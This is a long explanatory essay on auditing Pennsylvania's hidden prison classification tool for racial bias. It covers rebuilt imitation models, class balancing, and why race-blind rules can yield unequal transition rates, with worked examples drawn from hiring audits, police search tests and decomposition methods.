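Custody levels in the 2017 data are also oddly high. Hardyman and colleagues report that in early 2002, 40% of prisoners at intake were at minimum custody, 38% at medium and 17% at close. In the regression study, the shares at initial classification are 10%, 34% and 56%. The Department may have changed the tool after 2002. The study also covers people who were in prison in 2017, who tend to have longer sentences than the new arrivals counted in 2002.

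A third possibility is that some of the 7,699 people at level 4 were there by default. The researchers note, when they discuss reclassification, that the manual assigns newly received prisoners to level 4 until staff classify them. If the data included such prisoners, the model was partly learning to predict who had not yet been through PACT.

### Balancing the classes

With 7,699 people at level 4 and 51 at level 5, a model can score well by never predicting level 5. To prevent this, the researchers used SMOTE, which creates artificial records by blending similar real ones from the smaller class. If they brought every level up to the size of the largest, more than 99% of the level 5 records in the four-level model were artificial.

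Balancing helps a model recognise rare cases, but it also raises their predicted probability. In the data, the odds of being at level 5, maximum security, are 51 to 13,764. Giving level 5 and the other levels equal weight multiplies everyone's predicted odds of level 5 by about 270. A prisoner with a true 1% chance of maximum security would get a predicted chance of about 73%, so a model with a 50% cut-off would classify them as maximum security.

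In the ideal case, duplicating records shifts only the starting point and leaves the odds ratios roughly unchanged. Blending records can also change the odds ratios, especially when there are few real cases to blend. The shifted starting point alone is a serious problem for a transition test, because it changes who is near a threshold. A tester who added a disciplinary report to every record would move people across a threshold that balancing had put in the wrong place.

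These problems don't show that the race effect is spurious, and they could also hide a real one. If a tool added points for being Black, but Black prisoners had less time left to serve, leaving time to release out of the rebuilt model could hide some or all of the effect. The model's weight on race is therefore poor evidence for or against PACT using race.

### Why equally accurate imitations can disagree

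An imitation that matched the tool more closely on real records would help, but it could still differ from the tool on the altered records used in a race-stratified test.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White prisoners, everyone with three or more disciplinary reports has lost their prison job, and nobody else has. One imitation of the real tool assigns high security to anyone with at least three reports, and another assigns it to anyone who has lost their job. Both match the real tool on all 2,000 records.

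A tester now adds one report to every record without changing the job field. If 300 Black and 200 White prisoners had exactly two reports, the first imitation moves all 500 to high security, for a transition gap of ten percentage points, while the second moves nobody and has a gap of zero. We cannot tell from the original data which imitation is right, because no one in the data has three reports and a job.

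Real features rarely overlap that perfectly, so real data will usually rule out some imitations. But imitations that make mistakes can differ more. Two models that each get 83% of two-way decisions right could disagree on up to 34% of the original records, if they make their mistakes on different people. Different kinds of model can also respond differently to an added report. In a logistic regression, each added report keeps multiplying the odds. A random forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so a prisoner who already has as many reports as anyone in the data will get the same prediction after one more.

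The Pennsylvania researchers built both kinds of model from the same source of data. Applying the same input change to both would be an easy way to check how much a transition gap depends on which model is used to imitate PACT. If the gaps differed widely, neither would be good evidence about PACT. Similar gaps would be more reassuring, though both models could still share an error, because they were trained on records with the same omissions.

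### Uncertainty over repeated classifications

Dhar and colleagues are right that a tool's effect over many years can differ from its effect in one. Suppose a prisoner starts in low security and has a 10% chance of switching between low and high each year, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The probability of being in high security after n years is:

p = ½ × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

That is 10% after one year, 18% after two, 34% after five and 45% after ten. Modest noise each year makes it almost impossible to predict the eventual level from the starting level.

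Feedback between custody level and misconduct reports would keep prisoners in high security longer. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* cites earlier research that found a strong positive correlation between custody level and conduct violations. This may be because the tool identifies people who break rules, but closer supervision could also lead to more reports, which then keep people at a high level. If the chance of moving up stayed at 10% a year and the chance of moving down fell to 5%, in the long run prisoners would spend two thirds of their time in high security instead of half. If one of two identical prisoners started in high security by mistake, that prisoner would still be 44 percentage points more likely than the other to be there after five years.

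In a simulation with a rebuilt model, the model's mistakes also feed into the next round. If the rebuilt model were right 83% of the time, and its mistakes were independent from year to year, it would get only 57% of three-year histories completely right. Its mistakes probably aren't independent, because a model that misclassifies someone once is likely to do so again. More histories would then be completely right, but the errors would be concentrated on particular kinds of people. Either way, some of the variation in the simulation would come from the rebuilt model's errors.

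Researchers could test this with the Department's data, which cover 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017. Some long-serving prisoners should appear in more than one of those years, so researchers could start a simulation from those prisoners' 2012 levels and compare its results with their actual 2017 levels.

### Staff overrides

Even a perfect imitation of PACT would miss the effect of staff overrides, which are not part of the score. Staff make discretionary overrides based on their judgement of factors such as a prisoner's behaviour, mental health, programme needs or links to a gang. Administrative overrides apply law or Department policy, and staff must make them wherever they are relevant.

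In the regression study's data, 253 people received an override to a higher level at initial classification, and 2,797 did at reclassification. Being Black and being Hispanic were each significantly associated with overrides at reclassification, while sex was the only demographic feature with a significant association at initial classification. The researchers treat these results cautiously because their override models were less accurate than their models of PACT and struggled to identify the people whose level staff had raised. They also could not separate discretionary overrides from mandatory administrative ones, so the results don't show whether a racial difference raises questions about the policy or about the staff.

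Staff overrides can remove or enlarge a transition gap. Suppose the tool again moves 300 of 1,000 Black prisoners and 200 of 1,000 White prisoners up a level, a gap of ten percentage points. If staff then reverse 100 of the Black prisoners' moves, the final decisions have no gap. If they reverse 100 of the White prisoners' moves instead, the gap grows to 20 points. Prisoners are held at the final level, so an audit of the score alone could miss a harm or report one that staff had corrected.

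### The case for studying a hidden tool from outside

The researchers have good reason to work from an imitation of PACT. The tool affects people's lives in prison and perhaps their chances of parole, and outsiders have had little means of checking its supporters' claim, made since it began, that it would reduce bias. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* points out that few such analyses exist because the Department redacts the details and uses the tool only on prisoners. Even an imperfect imitation can show where the official account needs explaining.

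Massaro and colleagues argue more broadly that because the Department collects data on the drug use and mental health of prisoners but not of parole officers, analysts who use its data tend to look for the causes of failure in the prisoner. They want outsiders to use the same data to examine the institution. For example, an analyst could assess how far a parole officer influences whether someone violates parole, or how overcrowding affects a prisoner's behaviour.

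This is a strong case for asking the questions and making the Department answer them, and the regression can support it. Among people with complete records and similar values on the researchers' variables, Black prisoners were more likely to be in high security. The Department ought to be able to explain why. The explanation might be time to release, poor records, the default to level 4 or something in PACT itself. At reclassification, bias in disciplinary reports might also contribute.

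The imitation gives much weaker support to conclusions about the formula. For instance, the thesis's claim that PACT is not objective or unbiased depends on the imitation correctly capturing why prisoners get their levels, and a good match with the levels themselves can't establish that.

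## Why can a model that ignores race produce different transition rates?

A race-blind model can move more Black people than White people across a threshold because more of the Black people started just below it. The model responds to a given score in the same way whoever has it, but the two groups have different numbers of people at each score.

### The formula

Take a race-blind points tool and an input change that adds the same number of points to everyone. Let s be a person's score before the change. Then for racial group g:

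R_g = Σₛ p_g(s) × m(s)

Here p_g(s) is the share of group g with score s, and m(s) is 1 if the change moves a person with that score across a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The share p depends on the group, but m does not, because a race-blind tool with one set of thresholds moves either everyone with a given score or no one. Subtracting the White rate from the Black rate gives:

transition gap = Σₛ [p_Black(s) − p_White(s)] × m(s)

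If the two groups have the same score distribution, every bracket is zero and so is the gap. Any gap therefore comes from a difference between the distributions, which is a difference in composition.

The same reasoning applies to a trained model in which the effect of an extra disciplinary report depends on a person's other features. The whole record x now replaces the score s, and m(x) is 1 if the changed record gets a different category. A race-blind model gives identical records identical results before and after the change, so m(x) cannot depend on race.

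This is true even of a race-blind model that relies heavily on proxies. A proxy affects people's scores, so p_g already includes its effect. The formula shows where the gap arises, but it doesn't rule out discrimination.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool puts people with 0 to 3 points in low security, 4 to 6 in medium and 7 or more in high. The input change adds two points.

| Score before | White people per 100 | Black people per 100 | Effect of two more points |
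|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | None |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | Low to medium |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | Low to medium |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | Medium to high |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | Medium to high |
| 7 or more | 15 | 17 | None |

The transition rates are 45% for White people and 55% for Black people, a gap of ten percentage points, even though the rule does not use race. The whole gap comes from people with scores of 5 or 6, who make up 28% of Black people and 18% of White people.

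In each group, 27 out of 100 people move from low to medium security, but the transition rates differ because fewer Black people started in low security. Those 27 people are 47% of the 57 White people who started there and 60% of the 45 Black people who did.

Changing the tool or the test can reverse the gap without changing anyone's original score. Adding four points instead of two moves all 85 White people and 83 Black people who are not already in high security, so the gap becomes −2. If the test still adds two points but medium security starts at 2 instead of 4, people with 0, 1, 5 or 6 points move. This group has 48 White people and 46 Black people, so the gap is again −2.

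The distributions can produce only a limited gap. Adding points cannot move anyone already in high security, which starts at a score of 7. Below 7, Black people outnumber White people only at scores of 3, 5 and 6, by a total of 12. With that threshold, no race-blind version of this tool could have a gap of more than 12 points, however much the tester added to the scores. A larger gap would mean that the tool was responding to something other than the score.

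As in the earlier example, a race-based rule can also produce no gap here. If the tool adds one point to every Black person's total, the Black people who move are those who would otherwise have had 1, 2, 4 or 5 points. They are 45 of every 100 Black people, so both transition rates are 45%, even though the extra point has raised the number of Black people in high security from 17 to 31 per 100.

Score distributions do differ by race in practice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) discusses COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending without using race as an input. In Broward County, Florida, it was still much more likely to classify Black defendants as high risk. The researchers also prove that if a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given cost of detention, the best rule has one risk threshold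 for everyone. If the court must also detain equal shares of each racial group, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each race. Their result concerns who is above a threshold, while a transition rate concerns who crosses it, but in both cases one standard for everyone will usually produce unequal rates when the distributions differ.

### A real rule with points and categories

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Presentation for Proposed Criminal History Amendment* (2023) contains what is in effect a race-stratified test of a real rule. The federal sentencing guidelines give defendants points for their criminal history and sort them into six categories, from category I (0 or 1 point) to category VI (13 or more). The rule, which does not mention race, added two "status points" for anyone who committed their offence while under a criminal justice sentence, such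 as probation or parole.

The Commission was considering whether to drop the status points, so it worked out what would have happened to the 14,943 people who received them in fiscal year 2021. Without the two points, 9,125 of them, or 61%, would have been in a lower category. The presentation gives the racial make-up of the people who would move and of the whole group, and the transition rates calculated from these figures are about 52% for White people, 55% for Black people and 72% for Hispanic people. The Commission also considered cutting the two points to one, which gives rates of about 18%, 20% and 26%.

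The Black-White gap is therefore about three percentage points for one change and two for the other, while the Hispanic-White gap is about 20 and eight points, respectively. Part of the Hispanic-White gap may be related to offence type. Dropping the status points would move 75% of people sentenced for illegal re-entry to the United States, compared with 53% for drug trafficking and 54% for firearms offences.

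### People who cannot move

A ceiling effect can make a heavily penalised group look insensitive to the change, because members already in the top category cannot move up.

Suppose the tool in the worked example adds four points to every Black person's total. It then puts 69 of every 100 Black people in high security, and two more points move only the 21 with totals of 5 or 6. The transition rates are 21% for Black people and 45% for White people, a gap of −24 percentage points. The rate for Black people is lower because the tool had already put most of them in the highest category, but someone who saw only the rates might conclude that it treated Black people's disciplinary reports more leniently.

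The transition rates change if we exclude the people who started in high security, since they cannot move up. Of the remaining 31 Black people, 21 (68%) move up, compared with 53% of the remaining White people. But the excluded people are the ones whom the tool harmed most, which is another reason to publish the whole transition table.

Removing points instead of adding them only partly solves the problem. In the Commission's data, dropping the status points would move 69% to 72% of the people in categories III, IV and V to a lower category, but only 26% of those in category VI. Categories III to V each cover three scores, so losing two points moves anyone with one of the lower two scores down a category. Category VI has no upper limit, so a person who goes from 20 points to 18 stays in it. A group with many people far above the top threshold will look insensitive whether the tester adds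 points or removes them.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

Two groups can have the same average score and still have different transition rates. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10, but the standard deviation is 2 in one group and 4 in the other. If the threshold is 11, adding two points moves everyone who scored between 9 and 11 across the threshold, which is 38% of the less varied group and 20% of the more varied one. If the threshold is 17, the same change moves 0.6% of the less varied group and 6.6% of the more varied one across it.

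Economists know a version of this problem from hiring audits, in which researchers send matched Black and White testers to apply for the same jobs. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, sets out a critique that he and Siegelman had first made in 1993. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose productivity reaches a cut-off c. Productivity is the sum of x, the qualifications that the researchers have made equal, and u, everything they have not controlled. If u averages zero in both groups and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_g, then:

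probability of being hired = Φ((x − c) ÷ σ_g)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In Heckman's example, the cut-off is 0 for everyone, and σ is 1.5 for Black applicants and 1 for White applicants. If the researchers give both testers weak qualifications, with x at −1, the employer hires 25% of Black applicants and 16% of White applicants. If they give both strong qualifications, with x at 1, the figures are 75% and 84%.

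The more varied group has more people with an exceptionally high u and more with an exceptionally low u. Its members are therefore more likely to get the job when applicants are weakly qualified and need an exceptionally high u, and less likely when applicants are strongly qualified and fail only with an exceptionally low u. An audit could therefore find discrimination in either direction even when the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone.

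Unequal spread can also hide real discrimination. In Heckman's second example, the employer raises the cut-off for Black applicants to 0.25. When x is −1, it still hires a larger share of Black applicants, 20% against 16%. When x is −0.5, it hires 31% of each group, so the audit detects no discrimination.

Heckman applies this to audits in three cities. Both testers got the same result in 86% of the audits in Chicago, 75% in Washington and 87% in Denver. He sees at most a slight preference for White applicants, and argues that even this may be due to the level of qualifications the researchers chose. That conclusion seems hasty for Washington, where the White tester got the job in 46 of the 60 audits in which only one tester did. But his main point is sound, because an audit at a single level of qualifications cannot distinguish a higher cut-off from a different spread.

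### Correcting for unequal spread

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to separate them if researchers vary the applicants' qualifications. If u varies more in one group, visible qualifications have less influence on who gets hired in that group. For each group, Neumark's model estimates the effect of a qualification divided by that group's σ. If employers value the qualification equally in both groups, dividing one estimate by the other gives the ratio of the two σs. Researchers can then use that ratio to work out how much of the difference in hiring comes from employers valuing Black applicants less.

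He applied this to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with names that sounded Black or White. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. The experiment resembles a race-stratified test of employers, since the researchers improved résumés similarly in both groups and compared the responses. The difference could mean that employers give Black applicants less credit for their qualifications. Neumark's alternative is that employers give both groups the same credit, but u varies more among Black applicants.

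Neumark estimates that the Black spread is 1.15 to 1.37 times the White spread. In an analysis that ignores this difference, a Black-sounding name lowers the callback rate by about 3 percentage points. In Neumark's analysis, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduces the rate by 5 to 9 points, but the unequal spread offsets 3 to 6 of those points. Correcting for the unequal spread therefore strengthens the evidence of discrimination.

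This conclusion is rather uncertain. None of the estimated ratios differs significantly from 1, and the method assumes a normal distribution and equal value for each qualification. Neumark tested the equal-value assumption by checking whether different qualifications implied the same ratio of spreads. The data did not reject the assumption, but they did not confirm it either.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten experiments that had the necessary data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the job market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The loss of significance is hard to interpret because the correction makes estimates much less precise, which could be enough to make them insignificant.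 In the Bertrand and Mullainathan data, the standard error was 0.6 points before the correction and about 4 points for the corrected effect of employers' valuations.

Someone testing a prison's actual tool has an easier task than Heckman's auditors, who cannot observe u, because the tester can see every score and compare the two distributions. The tester loses this advantage when the tool is hidden and only a rebuilt model's scores are available.

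### The average and the margin

Research on police searches has a related problem, called infra-marginality. The outcome test, a common way to look for bias, compares how often searches of Black and White drivers find contraband. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often, the police may be searching them on weaker suspicion. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, points out that the success rate is an average over all searches, while the standard of suspicion concerns the marginal search, the one only just worth making.

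*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates how the same search threshold can produce different success rates for two groups. In its example, White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so searches of White drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%.

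Adding the search rate does not always help. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. These figures suggest that officers are harder on red drivers, which is true if the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But the figures fit equally well if the blue threshold is 25% and blue drivers' risks are more spread out, and then officers are harder on blue drivers.

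To avoid this problem, Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The average estimated search threshold was 15% for White drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers.

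Raleigh shows how the outcome test can mislead. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the White drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of White drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against White drivers, but the model estimates a lower search threshold for Black drivers, 6% against 9%. One likely reason is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they raise the average success rate without showing how little suspicion was enough for a search.

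These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, because two observed rates cannot determine both a threshold and a whole distribution. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) relies on a weaker assumption, that the share of people at a given risk level who belong to one group either only rises or only falls as risk increases. Under that assumption, Gaebler and Goel prove that if police search one group more often and a smaller share of those searches find contraband, the threshold for searching that group must be lower.

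The proof is by contradiction. If the group's threshold were not lower, police could not be searching the group more often if it were the less risky one, and their searches of it could not be succeeding less often if it were the riskier one. At least one of the two observations would be impossible, so when both hold, the threshold must be lower.

Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The results indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. The test can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other, as in the second red and blue scenario. The test's assumption held approximately in four datasets from lending, education and criminal justice, although the researchers could only estimate risk from incomplete records.

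Success rates average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Transition rates avoid this problem by counting only people close to the threshold, but they don't show whether it is in the same place for both races, so the tool that added one point for being Black could have no gap in transition rates. Gaebler and Goel's guarantee doesn't solve this, because it applies to decision rates and success rates, not transition rates.

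### Distance to the boundary

Machine-learning researchers study the same issue as a matter of distance. A classification model divides all possible records into regions, one for each category, and a record near the boundary between two regions needs only a small change to cross it. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term "robustness bias" for cases in which one group is significantly closer to a boundary than the others, or further from it. For a group P and a distance τ, they calculate:

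I_P(τ) = share of P that the model classifies correctly and that is more than τ from a boundary

If the model classifies everyone correctly, the rest of the group are the people whom some change of size τ could move across the boundary. Their share of the group is not quite a transition rate, because each person may need a different change to cross it.

Their simplest example compares two models that both classify every point in the same dataset correctly. Under the first model, a change of size τ can move 70% of one group's points across the boundary, compared with 30% of the other group's. Under the second, it can move 30% of the points in each group. The models differ only in the position of the boundary.

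The researchers also trained several image models to estimate people's ages from the face photographs in UTKFace, which are labelled by age, sex and race. In all the final models, photographs labelled "black" tended to be closer to a boundary than others, while those labelled "asian" tended to be further away. Because the direction was the same across models, Nanda and colleagues conclude that the data are partly responsible. But the size of the difference varied between models, so the choice of model matters too. These models are not strictly race-blind, since a photograph shows skin colour even if the model never receives a race label.

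In a race-blind model, any gap comes from p_g(s), the distribution of scores in each group. That distribution depends partly on how many points the designers assign to each feature. By choosing the points and the thresholds, they help determine who ends up near a threshold. In the worked example, starting medium security at 2 points instead of 4 changed the gap from 10 to −2. A prison that attributes a gap to the groups' different scores has not explained why it chose those points and thresholds.

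Making a model fairer by some other measure may bring people closer to a boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) shows mathematically that fairness constraints, which require a model to treat protected groups more alike, can reduce the average distance to the boundary, and that stricter constraints reduce it more. If a prison adjusted its tool to even out errors between races, small changes might therefore move more people across a boundary than before.

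### Why such a gap can still matter

A gap that comes entirely from the score distributions still describes a real difference in the risk of being misclassified. Suppose clerks wrongly add a disciplinary report worth two points to 10% of all records, regardless of race. The tool in the worked example also ignores race, but these errors would cause it to put 45 of every 1,000 White people and 55 of every 1,000 Black people in too high a category.

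The gap also compounds any inequality in the reports. If Black prisoners were twice as likely to get an undeserved report (20% versus 10%), 110 of every 1,000 Black prisoners would wrongly move up, compared with 45 of every 1,000 White prisoners. If the transition rate were 45% for both groups, the number of Black prisoners wrongly moved up would fall to 90 of every 1,000.

The tool may still be to blame when people are near a threshold because of their own records. Those records may justify the category they are in now, but they don't justify moving them to another one because of a mistake. Nanda and colleagues argue on similar grounds that random noise in the data should not affect one group more than another.

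The argument depends on which mistakes happen. People just below a threshold lose most from a false report, while people just above it gain most when a clerk forgets to record a real one. The gap between racial groups' transition rates can also change sign with the number of points added, so a test that adds four points is weak evidence about the harm from errors worth two.

Neumark regards the effect of unequal spread in hiring audits as largely an artefact, because researchers give their fictitious applicants a much narrower range of qualifications than real applicants have. A race-stratified test on a prison's own files avoids this problem because the prisoners near the thresholds are real.

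In the sentencing data, status points put 72% of Hispanic people and 52% of White people in a higher category than they would have been in without them. If status points were a poor predictor of who would reoffend, that burden would be hard to defend, even though the rule never mentions race.

A prison can reduce this kind of harm before it knows what caused the gap. For example, it could have a second person check any disciplinary report that would move someone across a threshold. That would protect whichever group has more people near a threshold.

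## How can one tell whether the model itself treats race differently?

As earlier examples showed, a tool can add points for being Black and still have equal transition rates, even if Black and White people have otherwise identical records.

Suppose both groups have the same distribution of race-neutral points, meaning points for everything except race. The thresholds are 4 and 7, as in the previous section's worked example. The tool adds one point to every Black person's total, and the input change then adds two points to everyone's total.

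| Race-neutral points | People per 100 in each group | White person after the change | Black person after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Stays in low | Stays in low |
| 1 | 10 | Stays in low | Low to medium |
| 2 | 15 | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| 3 | 12 | Low to medium | Stays in medium |
| 4 | 10 | Stays in medium | Medium to high |
| 5 | 10 | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| 6 | 8 | Medium to high | Stays in high |
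| 7 or more | 15 | Stays in high | Stays in high |

The transition rate is 45% for both groups. But before the input change, the tool puts 23% of Black people and 15% of White people in high security, and the point for being Black is the only reason for the difference.

With race-neutral points held equal, the change would affect 40 of every 100 people differently if they were of the other race. Twenty of them have 3 or 6 points, where the extra point has already put the Black person in the higher category, so only the White person moves. The other twenty have 1 or 4 points, where both people start in the same category but only the Black person's total reaches the next threshold. These differences cancel, so the gap is zero.

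### Comparing people with equal records

The unequal starting levels reveal the problem here only because we know the groups' records are the same. In real data the records usually differ, and a race-blind tool could then produce the same unequal levels. The most direct remedy is to match Black and White people whose records agree on everything except race and compare their results. In the row for 3 points, every White person moves and no Black person does. If the tool has no randomness and the records contain all its inputs, one such pair is enough to show that it treats equal records differently.

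The tester has to match people on the inputs, though, not on the tool's total. The total already includes the point for being Black, and everyone with a total of 5 moves to high security whatever their race, so matching on it would hide the difference the tester is looking for. Missing inputs can do the opposite and make the tool appear to treat race differently when it doesn't, because two prisoners who appear to match may differ in something the file leaves out, such as time left to serve.

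Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caught a mismatch of this kind in their own work. They sent five language models 40,726 requests to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients under names that signal race and gender. In a side test, they reworded the instructions for some of the job applications. The new wording seemed to turn a slight advantage for Black names into a disadvantage, with a raw difference of −0.32 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the Black names in this test happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. On applications that both groups shared, the rewording changed the racial difference by only −0.01.

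### Reweighting one group

Matching works record by record. To get a single figure for the whole group, a tester can give each White person a weight so that the White group as a whole has the same features as the Black group:

weight for record x = p_Black(x) ÷ p_White(x)

Here p_g(x) is the share of group g with record x, where the record excludes race. In the previous section's example of a race-blind tool, 14% of Black people and 8% of White people had 6 points, so each White person with 6 points gets a weight of 1.75. Each White person with no points gets a weight of 0.5. Reweighting raises the White transition rate from 45% to 55%, which closes the ten-percentage-point gap.

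In the new example, every weight is 1 because the groups already have the same distribution. Both rates stay at 45%, so reweighting does not detect the tool's use of race.

Most real records have too many features for a tester to count how many people share each combination. Testers usually estimate the propensity score e instead, which is the probability that a person with given features is Black. If the groups are the same size, the weight for a White person is e ÷ (1 − e). A White person with e = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a few unusual people can dominate the result.

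### Splitting the gap in two

Economists have long used a related method to study differences in pay between groups. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) calls it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Applied to transition rates, it is:

transition gap = Σₓ [p_Black(x) − p_White(x)] × m_White(x) + Σₓ p_Black(x) × [m_Black(x) − m_White(x)]

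As before, m is 1 if the input change moves a person with record x to another category and 0 if it does not, but it can now depend on race. The first sum is the composition part, the gap that would remain if the model treated everyone as it treats White people. The second sum is the part that arises when the model responds differently to Black and White people with the same record. In a race-blind model, m_Black and m_White are the same for every record, so the second sum is zero.

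*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the two parts the "composition effect" and the "structure effect". In studies of pay, researchers have to estimate the structure effect with a regression, and the estimate includes the effects of anything they failed to measure. A tester who has the model and all its inputs can calculate both parts exactly.

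In the new example, the composition part is zero because the groups have the same distribution. The second part comes from the four rows in which the races respond differently. Black people alone move at 1 and 4 points, and White people alone move at 3 and 6:

10 − 12 + 10 − 8 = 0

The decomposition also misses the tool's use of race, because differences with opposite signs cancel when it adds them up. A tester can avoid this by inspecting the difference at each score, or by adding up the absolute values, which here gives 40 of every 100 people.

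### The choice of reference group

The formula above applies the White rule to both groups to measure composition. Applying the Black rule instead, and weighting the unequal responses by White people's records, would be just as valid. One version can show that the model's use of race widens the gap while the other shows that it narrows it.

For example, Black people could have the score distribution they had in the previous section's example, which was 10, 8, 13, 14, 10, 14, 14 and 17 per 100. If they still get the extra point for being Black, but the input change adds one point instead of two, 27% of Black people and 20% of White people move.

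| Rule used to measure composition | Composition part | Unequal-response part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rule | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Black rule | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The first row compares Black people's actual transition rate with the 28% they would have under the White rule, so the tool's use of race seems to reduce the gap slightly. The second row compares the 25% that White people would have under the Black rule with their actual 20%, so the use of race seems to account for most of the gap. Both calculations are correct and free of sampling error.

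*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the reference group can also reverse signs in real data. Using intensive care records, the researchers divided the difference between men's and women's death rates into two parts in each of 139 subsets of patients, first with one sex as the reference and then with the other. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with a linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained machine-learning model. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. But Quintero and colleagues also show mathematically that reversals can occur even with large samples and a well-specified model. They advise analysts always to report the results for both reference groups, which takes a tester almost no extra work.

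### Records that only one group has

Matching, reweighting and decomposition all need some overlap between the groups' records. If no White person has a record like that of a particular Black person, there is nobody to match or give more weight to, and m_White for that record cannot be estimated from the data alone.

The lack of overlap can be severe even in very large datasets. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, studied 1.7 million Swiss employees. When they matched on every recorded feature that affects pay, they found no comparable man for 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector. The standard decomposition still produces an estimate in such cases, because its regression extrapolates to combinations of features that no man in the data has. Restricting the analysis to comparable people lowered the estimated unexplained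 pay gap by 6% to 50%, depending on the method and how strict the restriction was.

*Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (Ñopo, 2008) deals with this by splitting the gap into four parts. Two are the usual composition and unequal-response parts, calculated only for people with comparable records. The other two account for the people in each group who have no match.

For example, suppose 20% of Black people have records that no White person has. Of these, 60% change category, compared with 50% of other Black people, so the overall Black transition rate is 52%. If every White person has a match and the White rate is 45%, the gap is seven points. Five points are the difference between Black and White people who have matches, which the tester can split further. The other two arise because unmatched Black people change category more often, and matching cannot show whether the model would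 have treated White people with the same records differently.

A tester should therefore report how many people the comparison leaves out and what happened to them. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching exactly on a few of the most important features and approximately on the rest, using a propensity score. This keeps more people in the comparison, but some matched records will differ slightly, and near a threshold a slight difference can change someone's category.

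### Why an interaction can depend on the scale

Researchers who use regression often look for unequal responses by testing for an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For instance, a logistic regression might include a term that combines race with disciplinary reports. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, show that even if this term's coefficient is zero, a report can change the predicted probability by different amounts for the two groups. The coefficient describes log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), whereas a transition rate concerns probability, and an interaction can exist on one scale but not the other.

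Suppose one more report triples everyone's odds of high security:

| Prisoner | Before | After one more report | Change in probability | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3 |
| Black | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 3 |

On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, because the odds ratio is 3 in both rows. On the probability scale, the report raises the Black prisoner's chance by ten points more. If the White prisoner had started at 50% and the Black prisoner at 75%, the same report would have taken them to 75% and 90%, and the White prisoner's chance would have risen by ten points more. There can also be an interaction on the log-odds scale but none on the probability scale. A report that raises one prisoner's chance from 10% to 25% and another's from 50% to 65% adds 15 points to each, but the odds ratios are 3 and 1.86.

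This happens because a logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens out towards 0% and 100%, so the effect of a report depends on the person's starting probability. Norton, Wang and Ai give the correct calculation for two yes-or-no features in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. It takes the probability with both features, subtracts the probability with each one alone, and adds back the probability with neither. If the two prisoners in the table differ only in race, this is 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.10. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 economics articles from 1980 to 2000 that used such interactions, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

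In *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) distinguishes "mechanical" interactions, which come from the shape of the curve, from "conceptual" ones, in which one feature actually changes another's influence. He argues that the right scale depends on the question. Working out how many more prisoners will go to high security requires probabilities, including the mechanical part, while checking whether the model gives a report more weight for Black prisoners requires the coefficient.

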